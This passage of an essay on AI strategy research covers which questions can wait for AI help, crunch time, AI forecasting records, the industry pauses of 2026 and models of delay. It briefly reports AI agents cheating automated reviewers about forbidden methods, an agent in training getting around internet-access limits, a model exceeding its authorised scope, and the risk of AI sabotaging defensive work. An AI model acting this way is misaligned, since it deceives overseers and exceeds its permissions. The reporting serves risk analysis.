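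But the winner could break the promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that making such commitments credible is very challenging, and hope that AI could help. That might require AI so advanced that it is already clear who will win, and by then the loser has nothing left to trade. It is therefore much more useful now to research how to make the promise binding with present-day methods than to research exactly how the two countries should divide the benefits.

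Early work can also improve the help that AI later provides. When MacAskill and Moorhouse were writing in 2025, officials in sensitive posts in the US and UK could not easily use the strongest publicly available models, and changing procurement rules takes time. Even officials with access to a good AI adviser may not trust it, or may prefer one that flatters them. Good data and well-defined questions could make AI useful for a particular problem a few months sooner, which would be a long time during an intelligence explosion.

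### Fixed delays and handing work over

One reader of *Which questions can't we punt?* pointed out that strategic analysis consists almost entirely of thinking, whereas other preparations, such as monitoring and defence against biological threats, have delays that faster thinking can't remove. Suppose that such a defence takes a year to design and four years to build and install. If AI did the design work 100 times as fast, the total would fall from five years to just over four. Somebody would still have to see the need for the defence at least four years before an attack. Strategists therefore urgently need to work out which preparations have long fixed delays, even when the design work can wait.

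Another reader compared handing research to AI with hiring staff, which is easier for an employer who knows how to do the job. People who have tried to answer a question themselves are better at describing the task and spotting a bad answer. That would help with a problem Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors worry about, which is that early AI systems could bury researchers in convincing but worthless analysis. These benefits justify some work on questions that can wait, though perhaps only enough to produce a few good examples. The same reader wondered whether strategy researchers should devote themselves mainly to making the handover succeed, but that would leave fewer people to work on the decisions that come before the handover.

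### Three questions

These arguments suggest that a question can wait if AI will be able to help before anyone makes the decision, no preparation has to start sooner, no earlier choice will settle the matter, agreement will be no harder to reach by then, and the people deciding will have AI's help and use it. If any of these conditions fails, some part of the question needs work now.

MacAskill and Moorhouse give a good first example. Suppose an AI system is told to obey both the US Constitution and the president. Developers have to decide what it should do if the president gives an order that may be unconstitutional, and how sure it must be before it refuses. They need to do so before officials come to rely on such systems, which could happen long before AI gives good advice on constitutional questions. The first answer doesn't have to be perfect, because a developer can revise it with the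 next model, but a bad one could help a president stay in power illegally. As *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out, a regime could then save a copy of a perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies. The question fails the test's first condition, and since a company can act on an answer within months, even a short study could be useful.

How to divide the galaxies is a much better question to postpone. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that about ten billion galaxies may be within reach. Whoever settles a star system first may be able to defend it indefinitely, so the division could be irreversible, but it isn't urgent. Sending settlements to other stars would probably require an enormous expansion of industry, and by then AI will very probably have done far more thinking about the question than today's researchers could. Of all the questions,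 this one is the most likely to have a *p* above 90%.

Even so, one part of it can't wait, because countries may soon decide who can own resources mined from asteroids, and their decision could set a precedent for everything further away. In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and noted that the last significant one had lasted nearly 60 years almost unchanged. If its successor lasted as long, it would still apply in the 2080s. They suggest requiring a high degree of international consensus for any mission beyond the Solar System. Negotiators might accept such a clause easily because hardly anyone has a stake in it yet. A country with a decisive lead could still ignore it, though a clear breach of the law might prompt others to intervene while they still could. The clause is meant to leave open the question of how to share galaxies, so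 negotiators can draft it without a theory of how to do so.

The third question, what we owe to AI systems that may be conscious, is the hardest to classify. Nobody knows the criteria for consciousness, and better science, perhaps with AI's help, could make much of today's detailed work redundant. But companies are already shaping how their systems talk about themselves, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes commercial pressures in both directions. Customers may want companions that seem to have feelings, while developers have an interest in systems that deny being sentient, whether or not they are. Training a system to give either answer makes its self-reports less useful as evidence, so some choices made now could leave later researchers with less evidence to study.

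The two Forethought works differ in emphasis here. MacAskill and Moorhouse say the most important work right now is researching which rights for digital beings would be desirable, and under what conditions. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors would postpone much of that research, but not the questions of timing and of cheap provisional measures. One reader agreed that the detailed questions could wait but thought other work on AI welfare was worth doing now, mainly to prevent bad norms from becoming established.

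The disagreement depends largely on how long early norms last. If better arguments in 2032 could easily overturn a norm from 2027, nearly all of this work can wait. Factory farming suggests that better arguments may not be enough to end a practice that an industry profits from. Philosophers have criticised it since at least the 1970s, yet farms slaughter more than 70 billion chickens a year, and today's breeds grow around four times as fast as those of the 1950s.

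This favours rules that companies could adopt easily, before they have much to lose. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest, for example, that digital minds should be able to express their interests freely and accurately, and to refuse tasks for good reasons. Decisions about voting rights can wait until a government is seriously considering giving AI systems the vote. One vote for each running copy of an AI system would give most political power to whichever system copied itself fastest, but nobody has to choose a better rule before then.

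## Whether AI help with strategy will come before the decisions

Postponing a question helps only if AI becomes good at strategy before people make the decision, those people can get access to it, and they trust its answers enough to use them. If each condition has an 80% chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance that useful help arrives in time is about half. Research done today would then keep roughly half its value, by Ord's reasoning.

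### Crunch time

Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that AI help with strategy might arrive during a period she called crunch time. It starts when AI has automated nearly all the research at a leading AI company, and ends when AI is too powerful for anyone to control. By default she expects it to last about 12 months, though she also considers six or 18. AI could make as much progress in that time as people would otherwise have expected in ten years or more. Crunch time had not begun by November 2026, when METR understood that AI still needed human help with the most important parts of model training.

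Cotra's plan is to redirect as much AI labour as possible from improving AI to protecting people from it. AI systems would work on aligning their successors, patch software before attackers find the holes, develop defences against new pathogens and help governments negotiate. The plan works only if AI is very useful but still controllable for at least six months, and if people notice that this period has started.

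A year is short even with very fast analysts. The hypothetical study of licensing large training runs needed nine months of research, four months to reach officials and five for them to act. An AI that worked 100 times as fast would finish the research in under three days, but the other two stages would still take nine months. To inform that decision within the year, the right people would have to be using an AI that is good at strategy within the first three months of crunch time.

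Cotra thinks the most likely reason for the plan to fail is that companies won't redirect much labour. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all include AI's help in their safety plans, but when she spoke none had said what share of its AI labour or staff would work on safety at that stage. With competitors close behind, a company whose AI systems could do the work of 100,000 very capable people might assign only 100 of them, or 0.1%, to safety of any kind. If 50 people now work on AI macrostrategy, the hundredfold increase that Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors are waiting for would take the equivalent of 5,000 people, or 5% of that company's AI workforce.

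OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives automated safety research as one reason to automate AI research, but sets no share of resources for it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI tightened security around its Astra model because early tests suggested that it might have critical hacking abilities. According to the company's data, Astra's share of the computing power for reinforcement learning fell sharply over the following week, but work on other models grew enough to offset about 85% of the drop. A rule that only restricts one kind of research may therefore send the chips to another project that makes AI more capable. Using them for protection instead would require having that work already planned.

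Cotra would start now on the work that AI will be least able to speed up during crunch time. Stockpiling vaccines and protective equipment takes a long time, and she thinks officials would need years to get used to the idea of a treaty under which the United States and China slow AI down and use AI labour for protection. AI could later work out the terms, but people from both governments would still have to meet and agree to them. Human strategists could therefore concentrate on making the case for such a treaty and leave much of the detail for later.

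### Research with and without a score

The plan could also fail if AI's abilities arrive in the wrong order, which also worried Ord. Cotra expects AI to be weaker at tasks that look less like programming and machine learning, so it may not be good at policy design, negotiation or moral philosophy when crunch time starts. She hopes developers could use AI systems that are good at AI research to work on the missing skills. That would use up some of the 12 months, and the developers would still need a way to tell good strategic work from bad.

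Agents already do very well when they get a score for each attempt. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy, out of small language models. For each behaviour, five agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, write up a method, train the model for about half an hour and receive a score. The top method for each behaviour also improved the model on a test the agents didn't know about.

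For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours the researchers tackled, taking 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favoured the agents, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of about 150. Still, starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results, so they don't seem to need human direction on this kind of task.

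Strategists can't work this way, because no government can try 150 licensing laws and keep the one with the highest score. Chen and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to research whose results are hard to check. They also expect alignment to improve more slowly than capability if the worst failures appear only when an agent works for days.

OpenAI's "research intern" still needs frequent human help, even with well-defined tasks. When OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work, very little of it was high-level planning. This is only weak evidence that agents plan badly, since a plan takes fewer words than a program and researchers may prefer to choose their own priorities. The automated researcher OpenAI wants to build next could set its own research questions, according to Fortune (2026).

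In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing strategic judgement. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model that works with tables is given data unlike any it has seen before. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and a separate budget for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers on a six-point scale. They gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

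The agents did the engineering well. They fixed broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, although nine of the eleven colleagues who made a prediction had expected them to get stuck on errors. Both agents began with ideas much like those of the human authors. But they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and abandoned the most ambitious ones within ten hours. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. AI reviewers repeatedly criticised the drafts, often for the same faults that the human experts later found, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking the study. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar result.

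These faults would be serious in strategic analysis, because an analyst who tests an idea badly and reports the failure as a finding could talk a government out of a good policy. However, two papers are a very small sample, the graders knew that an AI had written the work, and developers have since released stronger models. The agents' literature reviews impressed both graders, so a strategist who supplies the judgement herself can already get useful help from AI.

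Published tests of AI on policy or strategy work are hard to find, but the design that Kirgis and colleagues used would suit them. A research group could give an agent the question behind one of its unpublished strategy reports and ask the report's authors to grade the answer. The authors might favour their own conclusions, and it could take years to find out who was right. But the group would still learn whether the agent noticed the considerations that they had taken months to find.

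### Forecasting tournaments

AI has a much better record in forecasting, where the answers eventually become known. A common measure is the Brier score, the average of

(*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the probability a forecaster gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model in its October 2025 sample scored 0.101 on the institute's test, ForecastBench, while superforecasters scored 0.081. The institute projected that models would catch up in late 2026. By July 2026 several AI systems probably had, according to its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

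Live contests show a similar change. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on Metaculus. A negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score | Significant win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
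| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer gap is too small to show that either team was better, though four of the ten professionals outscored every individual bot. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time on 5 September 2026, and other AIs came second and fifth. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. A year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he judged that they were now close.

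Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a commercial reason to dispute the claim of parity, but its objections have some merit. ForecastBench compares new AI systems with superforecasters it last polled in 2024, according to Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges this weakness and planned to poll superforecasters again in autumn 2026. In *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, Good Judgment adds that the test contains only yes-or-no questions, whereas leaders usually want probabilities for a range of outcomes and the reasoning behind them.

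Some of the questions also come from prediction markets, so forecasters can copy the market price. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous critic Dominus (2026) calculated that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had reliably beaten that price, and even the superforecasters' median had not. Strategists rarely have a market price to start from.

They also need forecasts that nobody can fully check. To decide whether to license large training runs, an official would want to know

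P(catastrophe without licensing) − P(catastrophe with licensing).

The government will choose only one of these policies, so nobody will see what would have happened under the other. An AI's good record on questions about the next few months is weak evidence that it could estimate both probabilities when the effects may take a decade to appear. AI forecasts are more useful today for parts of an analysis, such as the chance that Congress will pass a particular bill by June.

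### Who can use the best systems

Cotra told 80,000 Hours that the early part of crunch time would probably be fairly open, with the leading companies within a month of each other and competing for customers. She was much less sure about what would follow, because accelerating growth can turn a small lead into a large one. As an illustration, suppose a company's ability after *t* months is 1/(12 − *t*), which grows ever faster as the twelfth month approaches, and a rival follows the same path one month behind. The ratio of the leader's ability to the rival's is then

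(13 − *t*)/(12 − *t*).

The ratio is 1.08 at the start, 1.17 after six months and 2 after eleven. If both companies instead grew at the same constant rate, it would never change. A company with a large enough lead could keep its best system for itself and sell one only slightly better than its rivals' products.

Outsiders may also be unable to afford the best systems, because a company that sells them computing power can't use it for its own research. Cotra suggests that funders own shares in chip makers, which would rise with the price of computing power. Funders could also own chips and rent them out until crunch time, but they would still need a deal with a developer to run its newest model on them.

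Developers restricted several of their strongest models in 2026. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September and planned to open it to paying ChatGPT users within days, according to its launch announcement. Google also restricted access to Gemini 4 Argon at first, Business Today reported. OpenAI then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' account of a Wall Street Journal report.

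The limits on GPT-6 Astra probably made little difference to strategists. The planned delay was short, and the public version mainly refuses advanced hacking requests, which policy analysts don't need to make. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is a more worrying precedent, because a company can have good safety reasons to withhold its best system from the public during crunch time, when outsiders would most need its help.

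Cotra shares MacAskill and Moorhouse's worry that red tape will keep officials from using even commercially available models. Governments can fix this themselves and can start before crunch time, whereas companies decide whether to keep a model secret.

### Persuasive mistakes

Training AI to write policy papers could make it better at persuading people than at being right. As Cotra points out, a reader can approve of a white paper long before anyone knows whether its plan would work. A model trained on that approval would learn to write plans that look good to readers.

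Checking an AI's reports also becomes less useful as the AI becomes more persuasive. Suppose that 60% of its reports are sound, and an official's staff accept all of those and half of the unsound ones. Then 75% of the accepted reports are sound. If the AI becomes more persuasive without becoming more accurate, and the staff accept 90% of the unsound reports, the figure falls to 62.5%, barely above the 60% they would get by accepting everything.

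An honest mistake can be hard for an outsider to spot. One of the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested tried a few signals from inside a model, found nothing useful and concluded that no useful signal existed. The expert who graded its paper had spent months on the question and called this "a huge leap". A minister's adviser with an afternoon to read the paper might have believed the conclusion.

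AI systems can also deceive people deliberately. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most cases an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model hoping for a luckier score, but in eight it had tried to mislead the automated reviewer about a forbidden method. The researchers could detect this by reading the agents' code and reasoning. A strategy memo's quotations and arithmetic are easy to check, but it is much harder to tell whether the AI left out the best objection on purpose. Cotra thinks a misaligned AI would have a reason to sabotage any work that helped people defend themselves or think more clearly. People could protect themselves by checking everything, but that would slow the work towards human speed.

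There is little evidence on whether officials would act on strategic advice from AI. The Hindustan Times suggests that AI forecasters may persuade decision makers more easily because they can explain their reasoning. Sceptics can also check the forecasters' scores. But an AI that recommends a treaty has no comparable record, and a minister who follows its advice still has to defend the treaty to the public.

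### Building the tools early

One way to get a track record sooner is to build specialised tools with existing AI. Forethought's *AI tools for strategic awareness* proposes three.

The first, "ambient superforecasting", would let anyone type in a question about the future and get a probability as good as a superforecaster's. AI is close to this for short-range yes-or-no questions. To use it for strategy, someone would also have to turn vague worries, such as whether an AI race is getting out of hand, into questions with clear answers. The tool would then need a public record of its long-range forecasts, which takes years to build.

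A tool for "scenario planning on tap" could help people explore what might follow from different choices. Developers can't score scenarios the way ForecastBench scores forecasts, so they would need another test. They could give the tool to half the teams in a government planning exercise and see whether those teams notice more risks than the others.

A reader with experience of scenario planning objected that much of its benefit comes from getting the right people together to think about the future. If AI did this thinking for them, officials might lose the skill and consider only the few options it offered. The objection is weaker if officials write their own scenarios first and then ask the AI what they have missed.

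Forethought's remaining proposal is automated open-source intelligence, the analysis of publicly available information. It would give everyone professional-grade political analysis and make it easier to see when someone is acting out of self-interest. Readers could check its factual claims if each one linked to a public document. Claims about motives are harder to verify, so the tool would need a way to correct false accusations quickly.

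Cotra wants research groups to keep testing whether AI can do their work, and funders to track how much of their money pays for AI. Funders may also need a faster way to make decisions. At Open Philanthropy, a junior employee's proposal could pass through two to four layers of approval, and Cotra doubted that this process would suit a billion-dollar decision during crunch time. She would also like AI companies to gradually increase the share of AI labour they devote to safety, because large organisations find sudden changes difficult.

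Strategy researchers can help by giving developers examples to test their models on. A group could keep its rejected drafts, with notes on what was wrong with each, and ask every new model to find the faults. If the notes stay private, a model can't have learned the answers in training.

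## Delaying the decisions to gain time for analysis

If neither people nor AI systems can finish an analysis before a decision window closes, somebody could try to keep the window open longer. For example, if a study has a lead time of 18 months and the window has an average of 24 months left, with the same chance of closing each month, the study has a 47% chance of arriving in time. If governments or companies delay the decision for 12 months, and nobody can make it during that time, the window has to stay open for only six months after the delay, and the study's chance rises to 78%. These figures, like the earlier ones, are illustrative.

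The gain depends on the 12 months being guaranteed. If the delay only raises the average time left from 24 months to 36, so that the decision could still come next week, the chance of finishing the analysis in time is 61%. Researchers also have to use the time. If they do nothing until the delay is over, their chance is still 47%.

Delays differ in which decisions they postpone. A company that pauses training puts off the choices that depend on its next model, but its existing models stay in use. A company that postpones a release protects the public from misuse of the model, but it does not delay the automation of its own research if its staff already use the model internally. Outside analysts also cannot study the model until they have access to it.

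Decision makers can also go ahead but keep the choice reversible, for example by selling access to a model without publishing its weights. An agreement between companies or states to go more slowly could postpone nearly every decision about AI, but it would take the longest to arrange.

### Option value

Option value is economists' term for the benefit of keeping a choice open until more information arrives. It is high when people can't undo a mistake and useful information is coming.

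Suppose a developer is deciding whether to publish a model's weights now or in six months. Let *b* be the chance that publication would do serious harm, *H* the size of that harm, *s* the chance that six months of study would reveal the danger, and *d* the benefit lost by publishing a harmless model late. If a harmless model always passes the study, waiting is better when

*b* × *s* × *H* > (1 − *b*) × *d*.

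With a 20% chance of harm, a harm of 30 units and a delay cost of 1 unit, the right-hand side is 0.8. If the study is certain to reveal any danger, the left-hand side is 6, so the developer should wait. Waiting is still better if the study has at least a 14% chance of revealing the danger. If nobody studies the model, *s* is zero and the delay only costs money. If the developer could take the weights back after a harm of 2 units, the left-hand side would be at most 0.4, so the developer should publish at once.

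*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) applies similar reasoning to the launch of superintelligence. In one of its models, a system's chance of causing a catastrophe is one of seven values from 1% to 99%, and the developers don't know which. They test it repeatedly, and a system with a risk of *r* fails each test with probability *r*.

Such tests are good at identifying terrible systems but poor at finer distinctions. If the risk stays constant, a system with a 10% risk passes five tests in a row 59% of the time, one with a 20% risk 33% of the time, and one with an 80% risk almost never. Bostrom concludes that developers should choose a rule for responding to the results instead of a fixed launch date. He adds that the tests are valuable only if the people in charge are willing to let the results change their decision. The same is true of any strategic analysis done during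 a pause.

### Pauses and calls for them in 2026

On 28 July, two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to prepare for a slowdown. Their letter, "Pacing the Frontier", had 1,134 signatories when it appeared (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). A day later it had more than 1,200, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Fortune, 2026).

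The open letter from frontier lab employees called for the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would require, but not yet for a slowdown itself. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, argued that without this groundwork, companies and governments would be unable to coordinate later or would have to use much worse methods. Working out what the tools should be is itself strategic analysis that takes a long time.

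OpenAI paused some of its work that summer. Altman said on a podcast that the industry might have to slow down to give society time to "harden", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 18 August the company announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models it meant to release. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reported that OpenAI's largest planned training run also remained on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, according to a post it published in September.

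A wider pause followed in September, after an agent in training got around limits on its internet access. OpenAI said it would stop all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models until it had better safeguards, according to the Press Trust of India and the Associated Press. By 16 November it had agreed to let METR assess its largest reinforcement learning run, so large-scale training had probably resumed or was about to. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of poor results in safety tests, and on 23 November Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) still described that release as abandoned.

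In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei argued for slowing the whole industry. He believed that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time to improve alignment. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. This is a good argument about alignment research, but it applies less to strategic analysis. In 2023, for instance, researchers did not need a stronger model to study how two governments might verify a treaty.

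On 22 November Pachocki proposed that all developers agree not to cross certain limits until they could understand and monitor their models better. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that Altman endorsed the idea, but that Pachocki gave no initial limit or starting date. One possible measure is perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting the next piece of text. According to Exame, laboratories test on different data, and later training can make a model more capable without changing the perplexity measured earlier. Someone would have to solve both problems before companies could sign an agreement.

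Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November, moving the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January. Pre-training is the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. UA.News' *US company Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks* reports that the company may extend the delay and that research continues on a smaller scale. Anthropic separately held back the release of some models and the full internal use of an advanced one.

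The company also promised to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it in research to make AI more capable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a legal waiting period for all frontier companies of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen. But he rejected a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

Outsiders can't easily check Anthropic's delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside the company had seen the original date and that Anthropic decides when its safety work is finished. But the company had already told investors in a 26 October filing that it had put off pre-training for more than a month. Because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, the blogger believes that some delay took place.

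President Trump refused to slow AI down. He replied to Amodei's September essay that "whoever wins AI wins" (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). Chinese state media were also hostile, and the Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb China's development. In late November, The Straits Times still described Trump as opposed to broad restrictions and expected him to clash with the incoming Democratic Congress.

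The United States and China did agree to talk about AI. On 25 September, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Reuters and Axios. China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Amodei applauded the incident hotline in a footnote to his November essay, citing the White House announcement. The hotline doesn't slow AI development, though diplomats could one day use the dialogue to negotiate a slower pace.

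### How much time these steps could buy

A six-week delay in training can postpone dangerous AI by much less than six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate the effect of Anthropic's training delay. In the model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the true effect is slightly larger.

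If the 14-day wait applied throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. That last estimate generously assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. All the estimates are very uncertain.

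The table applies these delays to the 18-month study, on the assumption that the decision moves back by as much as the capabilities do.

| Step | Delay | Chance that the study is in time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 47% |
| Anthropic's training delay | 2–3 days | 47% |
| 14-day wait | 2–4 weeks | 48–49% |
| 60–90-day wait | 2–5 months | 51–58% |
| Amodei's extra year | 12 months | 78% |
| Amodei's extra two years | 24 months | 100% |

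Anthropic's own steps would give a long study little extra time. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the promised 14-day wait almost absurdly short. On his optimistic assumption that rapid self-improvement takes six more generations of Claude, six such waits would add at most 12 weeks.

A delay gains more time for analysis when the decision depends directly on the delayed event. If Anthropic is choosing the safety rules for its next training run, moving the run six weeks, from November to January, gives anyone with advice on those rules the full six weeks, even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as before. That is enough time for someone who already knows the company to write a short memo.

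### What the companies did with the time

The announced pauses were for security and technical safety work, and the companies did not mention strategic analysis in their accounts. According to PYMNTS, OpenAI used its two-week pause in August to harden its research environments and extend its monitoring.

Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* gives a longer list for Anthropic. The company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues, built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and started replacing outside software with its own. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. That second group alone may be larger than the field of AI macrostrategy, which 80,000 Hours put at dozens of researchers.

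Most of these people are engineers, so it makes sense for them to work on security. Their work also gives strategists more time. If somebody steals a model's weights, the developer can no longer decide whether to withhold them. But security work doesn't show whether a treaty would be better than a national law, or who should control the next generation of systems.

According to the Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wanted companies to use the extra time to run their operations better, align their models, learn what happens inside them and test them more thoroughly. His September essay adds that a slower pace would leave more time for public deliberation. Of these uses, public deliberation comes closest to strategic analysis, but he assigned no one to organise it.

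Outside researchers did study the slowdown itself. Lifland's group spent several months comparing ways to pace AI and had written about waiting periods before Amodei proposed his, though Lifland doesn't claim that Amodei took the idea from them. Their work shows that analysts can use a pause without a company's permission, as long as they know it is happening. Anthropic's delay became widely known only on 30 November, when much of it may already have passed.

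### Whether to delay early or late

In the simple calculation, a guaranteed year starting today and a year added just before the decision both give the study a 78% chance of being ready in time, provided that researchers work the whole time. The later delay also has option value, because decision-makers can skip it if the analysis is already finished.

*Slowing AI*, a short forum analysis, concludes that, roughly, time is more valuable near the end, though how much more depends on what people want to use it for. By then researchers have stronger models to study and a clearer picture of the critical systems, and governments are paying more attention. The analysis lists strategy and governance research among the uses for extra time. But many of the advantages depend on people realising that they are near the end.

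According to the analysis, slowing down now also mostly doesn't prevent slowing down later. A policy that works once makes similar policies more likely. The exception is a slowdown that uses up a company's lead over its rivals, since the company can use that lead only once. A temporary ban on training runs above a certain size would hold back the leaders while the others caught up. Making computing power more expensive would slow everyone about equally, and keeping research ideas from spreading would mainly slow the followers. An early delay should therefore use methods that leave the leaders enough of a lead to stop later.

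Bostrom similarly concludes from his model that, for many combinations of risk and safety progress, the best policy is to reach AGI capability quickly and then pause for months or a small number of years. In some cases, the best policy even includes speeding up beforehand. He assumes that safety research makes moderate progress until developers have a system capable of AGI. Progress is then very fast for some weeks or months, because they can study the real system, and fairly fast for about another year, after which the easier problems run out.

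Speeding up AI development would be bad for much strategic analysis. An early delay gives more time for the choices that come first, such as the conditions on automated AI research, while a pause after AGI would come too late for them. Strategists may also need a longer pause after AGI than safety researchers do. In the licensing example, officials would still need nine months after AI had finished the research, so a three-month pause would be long enough only if the briefing had started well before the pause.

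### Rivals who keep going

If only one company pauses, its competitors can make the decision instead, so the worldwide delay can't be much longer than that company's lead. Mathur reports that Amodei thinks leading American companies are often only a few months apart and Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind.

If the leader is three months ahead and stops for a year, the decision on automated research is delayed by only three months. The 18-month study then has a 54% chance of being in time, compared with 78% if the decision were delayed by the full year. If all American companies stopped together, they could gain six to 12 months before China caught up, which would give the study a 61% to 78% chance. They would then have no lead left for another slowdown.

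Amodei would slow down by less than the American lead over China, and try to extend that lead by keeping advanced chips and stolen models out of China. Lifland doubts that this is enough. He thinks the world needs many years to learn how to build superintelligence safely, far more than the lead allows. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the race.

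Mowshowitz thinks China would do less with a lead than Amodei fears. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause by all relevant parties. The answer would show whether China is his real objection or he would want to continue even if every rival stopped. Their disagreement matters to strategists because research on verifying a joint pause is much more valuable if fear of rivals is the main obstacle to one.

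### Catching up after a pause

People can still make better chips and find better algorithms during a pause in training. Bostrom warns that when training resumes, progress could jump ahead and be more dangerous than steady progress, and society would have had no chance to get used to the systems in between. Lifland estimates that about 40 of the 42 days of Anthropic's delay are recovered, which is a small-scale example of this catching up.

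Developers can reduce the problem by restricting research as well as the training run. The AI Futures Project favours a cap on the computing power that companies may use for AI research and development. A waiting period also slows the research itself, which helps to explain why waiting 14 days with each AI model gains more time in Lifland's model than a six-week training delay. A pause that developers later make up for can still help with a decision that falls during it, but analysts should expect less time than usual before the next decision.

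### Lost benefits

Delay also means more deaths if advanced AI would cure diseases. Bostrom points out that 170,000 people die every day. In his simplest model, people alive today have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, so launching it at once would increase their life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone was below 97%.

That result compares launching now with never launching. A simplified version of his timing model gives a more useful rule. If people have 40 years left on average and a constant risk of death, about 2.5% of them die in each year of waiting. Waiting another year is then worthwhile if

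yearly fall in the risk of catastrophe > 2.5% × chance that a launch would go well.

Suppose that the risk starts at 50%. If safety research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the gain from waiting another year equals the loss after about nine years, when the risk has fallen to around 20%. If research halves the risk every year, the developers should launch after about four years, because there is soon little risk left to remove. If it removes only 1% of the remaining risk each year, they should launch at once. Bostrom also finds that the best delay is longest when safety progress is neither very fast nor very slow.

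These results count only people alive today. In a preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that he left out the aim of minimising existential risk. If humanity's survival matters most, the risk of waiting is that some other catastrophe destroys humanity first. Replacing the 2.5% with a guess of 0.1% a year for that risk lengthens the nine-year wait to about 38 years. Bostrom's paper is therefore strong evidence against long delays only for readers who accept its moral starting point.

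A short delay is easier to defend on either view. Even if we count only people alive today, waiting a year is worthwhile in this model if it reduces a 20% risk of catastrophe to below about 18%. Better strategic analysis could help reduce the risk by that much, for instance by stopping a government from rushing an unsafe system into use.

### Control by worse actors

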